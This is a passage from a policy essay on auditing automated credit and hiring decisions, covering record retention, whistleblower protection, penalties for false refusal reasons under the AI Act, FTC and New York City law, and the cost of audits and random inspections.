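Even an auditor with full access rights will find nothing if the provider has kept no records. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a system for recording and verifying automated claims, argues that a rejected candidate or an auditor needs evidence of what the system claimed about that candidate and which source it relied on. Without a record of both, an auditor has to reconstruct each score from logs. In Wilk's case, the bank should keep her file as the software read it, the scorecard version, the points, the letter and the reviewer's log.

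The AI Act will generally require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. American lenders must keep credit applications and related records for 25 months. Disputes can outlast both periods. An Austrian one over a €10 phone contract has lasted more than five years. It makes more sense to tie the retention period to the deadline for challenging a decision, and to extend it whenever someone complains. Long storage reduces the privacy of people a bank turned away, so the bank should keep these records separate from its marketing and lending data.

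Some facts are never logged. If the credit manager told staff to pick whichever reason caused the least trouble, the evidence is probably in an email or somebody's memory. Journalists learned about Cigna's 1.2-second reviews and Meta's search lists from internal documents, not from audits. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That protection should also cover an auditor's employees, who may see a misleading report being written but hesitate to disclose it because of a confidentiality agreement with the provider.

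### Penalties for false statements

A provider can make false statements to the person it refuses, to the public, or to an auditor or regulator. Lawmakers have been clearest about false statements to auditors and regulators. Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or, for large companies, 1% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

Consumer-protection law covers many false statements to the public. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without evidence to support the claim. The settlement banned such unsupported claims but included no fine. American law on deceptive practices generally doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive, which helps in cases involving automated letters, where intent is hard to prove.

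New York City also bans deceptive trade practices. WilmerHale explains that the city's consumer protection department can subpoena documents, sue, and seek penalties and repayment to consumers. A proposed law, introduced on 12 November 2026, would also make it easier to act against businesses that unfairly exploit a consumer's lack of knowledge. But because the ban concerns consumer goods and services, it fits a false reason for refusing credit much better than a false reason for rejecting a job applicant.

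The size of a fine matters less than the chance of having to pay it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single violation. If compliance cost an employer $50,000, complying would save money only if the employer otherwise had more than a 9% chance of paying the maximum fine. With few complaints and few inspections, the real chance was probably far lower. Fear of a discrimination lawsuit over published results would discourage compliance further.

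Penalties can also encourage vagueness. If a bank is penalized for every wrong reason but not for vague ones, it will go back to writing "after careful consideration", so regulators have to punish vagueness too. They should be much more lenient with a bank that finds and corrects its own error than with one that never checked its letters, and most severe with one that knew the reason was false. Because penalties alone don't get applicants like Wilk a loan, an order against the bank should also make it send correct reasons to everyone who received false ones and reconsider their applications.

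### What audits cost and who should bear it

Suppose a thorough annual audit costs €60,000. Wilk's bank refuses 9,000 applications a month, or 108,000 a year, so the audit would cost it about 56 cents per refusal. A small lender that refuses 300 people a year would pay €200 per refusal, which might be enough to make it stop lending to people like her. Small lenders that rent the same scoring model could share an audit of the model, provided the auditor also checks each lender's letters and reports the results for each lender separately.

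The benefits are harder to measure. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it, or merely made it harder to monitor. Supporters of audits can reasonably reply that the city barely enforced the law, but that doesn't show a better-enforced version would be worth its cost.

A legislator can limit the expense by requiring every lender to keep records, file a statement about coverage and send accurate letters, which cost little after setup, and reserving full inspections for a random few. A regulator could choose 5% of lenders at random each year and inspect them with access to the model, the logs and the staff. In a market of 400 lenders, that means 20 inspections a year, and each lender would have about a 23% chance of at least one inspection within five years. That may be enough to make honest letters cheaper than false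 ones if fines reflect how many people received a false reason and how long the lender let it continue.
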